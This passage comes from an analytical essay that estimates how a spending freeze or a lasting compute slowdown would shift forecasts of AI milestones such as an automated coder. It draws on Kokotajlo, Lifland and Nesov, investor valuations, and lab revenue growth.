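| Building and equipping a data centre becomes 25% cheaper | 10 months |
| The leading lab's share of compute keeps growing 1.5-fold a year | 10 months |
| Algorithms keep improving at their old pace | 8 months |
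| Compute per dollar grows only 1.3-fold a year | 17 months |

The installed stock of AI chips is a better guide than chip sales to what labs can train. Most of the damage from a spending slump shows up later in the stock than in sales, because the stock keeps falling further behind its pre-slump path for several years after spending starts growing again.

Lower demand would probably make chips cheaper. In a discussion of AI spending that began in 2025, one commenter estimated that data centres would cost 30% to 60% less if most of Nvidia's profit margin disappeared. Another estimated that the margin was only about 25% of the cost of a data centre, the figure in the table. This would be a one-time saving. Prices could also fall because chip factories built for a boom would compete for fewer orders, as the low pass-through in a shortage suggests.

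A longer freeze could also make chips improve more slowly, so the last row of the table uses the pre-boom rate of 30% a year. A two-year freeze might end before this effect became noticeable.

At the growth rates in Whitfill and colleagues' example, algorithms accounted for about 44% of the recent growth in effective compute. If algorithmic progress didn't depend on compute, a freeze would slow only the other 56%. Whitfill and colleagues think it does depend on compute, but the effect of a freeze may take time to appear. A commenter in the same discussion guessed that algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if labs stopped adding compute and staff. If that is right, a two-year freeze would cause a delay closer to 8 months than to 14.

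If data centres became 25% cheaper and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the delay would be about 6 months. So a two-year freeze would plausibly cause a delay of 6 to 18 months.

### How much forecasters already disagree

In his April *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a lab would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030. They changed their forecasts mainly because new models had done well on METR's tasks and time horizons seemed to be doubling faster. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

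The two forecasters use the same model, but their forecasts differ by two years, and each forecaster's own uncertainty is far wider. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined AGI.

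A 20% chance of a 14-month delay shifts the expected date by about three months. Kokotajlo's median moved about six times as far in a single quarter. The risk of a temporary freeze therefore has too small an effect to matter much in a forecast like his or Lifland's. If a freeze began, a forecaster should add most of the 14 months, but even that change would be smaller than Kokotajlo's in April.

### A slowdown that doesn't end

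A permanent slowdown could have a much larger effect. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) argues that labs can't keep increasing their spending at the recent pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success.

He estimates that the compute in a frontier training system was growing 3.55-fold a year and its cost 2.35-fold. At that pace a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he considers implausible. Once spending stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

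In the discussion below the essay, Nesov allows for some further growth in spending, because AI companies would keep getting richer even with today's technology. If spending grew 10% a year after the slowdown, compute would grow about 55% a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045.

The table applies both growth rates to an AI milestone, assuming that the slowdown starts in January 2029 and that capabilities grow in proportion to compute.

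| Date on the old trend | If compute then grows 1.55-fold a year | If compute then grows 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | mid-2028 | mid-2028 |
| Mid-2030 | 2033 | 2034 |
| Mid-2032 | 2039 | 2042 |

Nesov's argument makes no difference to Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028, but it could push Lifland's median of mid-2030 back four years. If Lifland saw a 20% chance of the more severe slowdown and had not already allowed for it, his expected date would move by about 10 months. For a forecaster with a median of mid-2032, the expected shift would be about two years. Money can therefore have a large effect on forecasts that put AI milestones in the 2030s. The effect is smaller if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute, in which case the more severe slowdown would move the mid-2030 milestone only to mid-2031.

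Nesov's argument depends on how much AI companies can earn. He thought a product mildly useful to everyone might bring in around $100 billion a year, as the largest technology companies' products do. A single AI company might then spend about $200 billion every two years on data centres. By October 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $81 billion. It was spending about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, and that spending was growing fourfold annually. At that rate, it would pass Nesov's steady level of $100 billion a year during 2027. His ceiling was probably too low for the most successful lab, but not every lab can count on such growth, as OpenAI's revenue has stalled.

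Nesov also expected labs to run short of text to train on. A model trained on the $140 billion system could need 1,400 trillion tokens, while the largest datasets developers had disclosed contained about 40 trillion. Labs can repeat text several times before it loses most of its value, but this wouldn't fully close the gap. In 2025 he doubted that training models to reason would give them many new abilities. Reasoning models have kept improving quickly since, so a shortage of text looks less serious than it did.

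### What investors seem to expect

The essay *Finance and AI Timelines* argues from valuations in the spring of 2025 that Wall Street expected AI to be about as transformative as the search engine. At the time, investors valued OpenAI at $260 billion, Anthropic at $61.5 billion and Safe Superintelligence, a lab with no product, at $32 billion. The essay argues that investors betting mainly on AGI would have had little reason to value OpenAI, whose advantage was its famous consumer brand, at four times as much as Anthropic, whose models seemed better at coding.

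The essay predicts that a bear market, a long fall in share prices, would make investors demand profits, so labs would move researchers from ambitious projects to ordinary products such as customer-service software. Work on AI that does AI research would be hurt most, because it earns nothing until it leads to AGI. This shift would slow progress even if labs kept their chips, and the spending-freeze calculation doesn't include that effect.

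By November 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, more than the $1.25 trillion at which OpenAI was raising money, so OpenAI's consumer brand was no longer enough to make it the more valuable lab. Investors still rewarded revenue growth, as the essay predicted, but some of that revenue came from the kind of AI the essay predicted they would neglect. Kokotajlo notes that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Programmers buy the same tools that labs use to speed up their own research, so pressure to make money might not slow that research much.

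One commenter on the essay added that OpenAI had few ways to raise profits quickly other than cutting research spending, much of which goes to compute. That supports the claim that a bear market would slow OpenAI. Another commenter pointed out that Google had recently caught up with or overtaken the startups while funding its own work. If investors forced OpenAI to slow down, Google could continue, so progress at the frontier might slow less than progress at OpenAI.

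### Why money may not decide the date

Frontier labs' revenue could replace outside capital before investors lose patience. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites revenue growth of about 4.1-fold a year at these labs. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of roughly $131 billion in autumn 2026, compared with annualised capex of about $743 billion at the five hyperscalers.

| Yearly growth in the two labs' revenue | Time for revenue to match capex that grows 1.7-fold a year |
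|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | about 2 years |
| 3-fold | about 3 years |
| 2-fold | about 11 years |

This comparison is demanding, because the hyperscalers earn money from many other customers and the labs also have to pay staff. But it shows how much the industry's need for investors' money depends on the labs' revenue growth. At the faster growth rates, the industry needs that money for only a few more years. If the labs' revenue only doubles each year, investors have to keep funding the industry for much longer or capex has to slow down.

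AI might also automate most AI research before a shortage of money could have much effect. If this happens in mid-2028, as Kokotajlo forecasts, labs will mostly have trained the models that do it on chips ordered by 2027. In most simulations of the AI Futures model, software contributes more to progress towards AGI than extra compute does.

Compute still matters in that model after AI has taken over the research. The forecasters tested whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress just by getting better at choosing and interpreting experiments, without more compute or further improvements in coding. Under their median assumptions it couldn't, because each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. Successive doublings got faster in only 38% of simulations. A funding collapse that came too late to delay an automated coder could therefore still delay superintelligence,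 meaning AI that is far better than the best people at almost all intellectual work.

A forecast that extends a trend in capabilities already accounts for the spending that helped produce it. Continued growth in investment is therefore a reason to expect the trend to continue, not to speed up. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that the largest models of 2030 will require hundreds of billions of dollars if current trends continue, and lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons why those trends might not continue. A record fundraising round that only keeps spending on trend should not change the forecast date, but a lasting freeze in investment should push it back.

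Forecasters who already assume slower compute growth, as the AI Futures group did in December 2025, should subtract that allowance before adding a delay for a crash. Otherwise they would count part of the slowdown twice.
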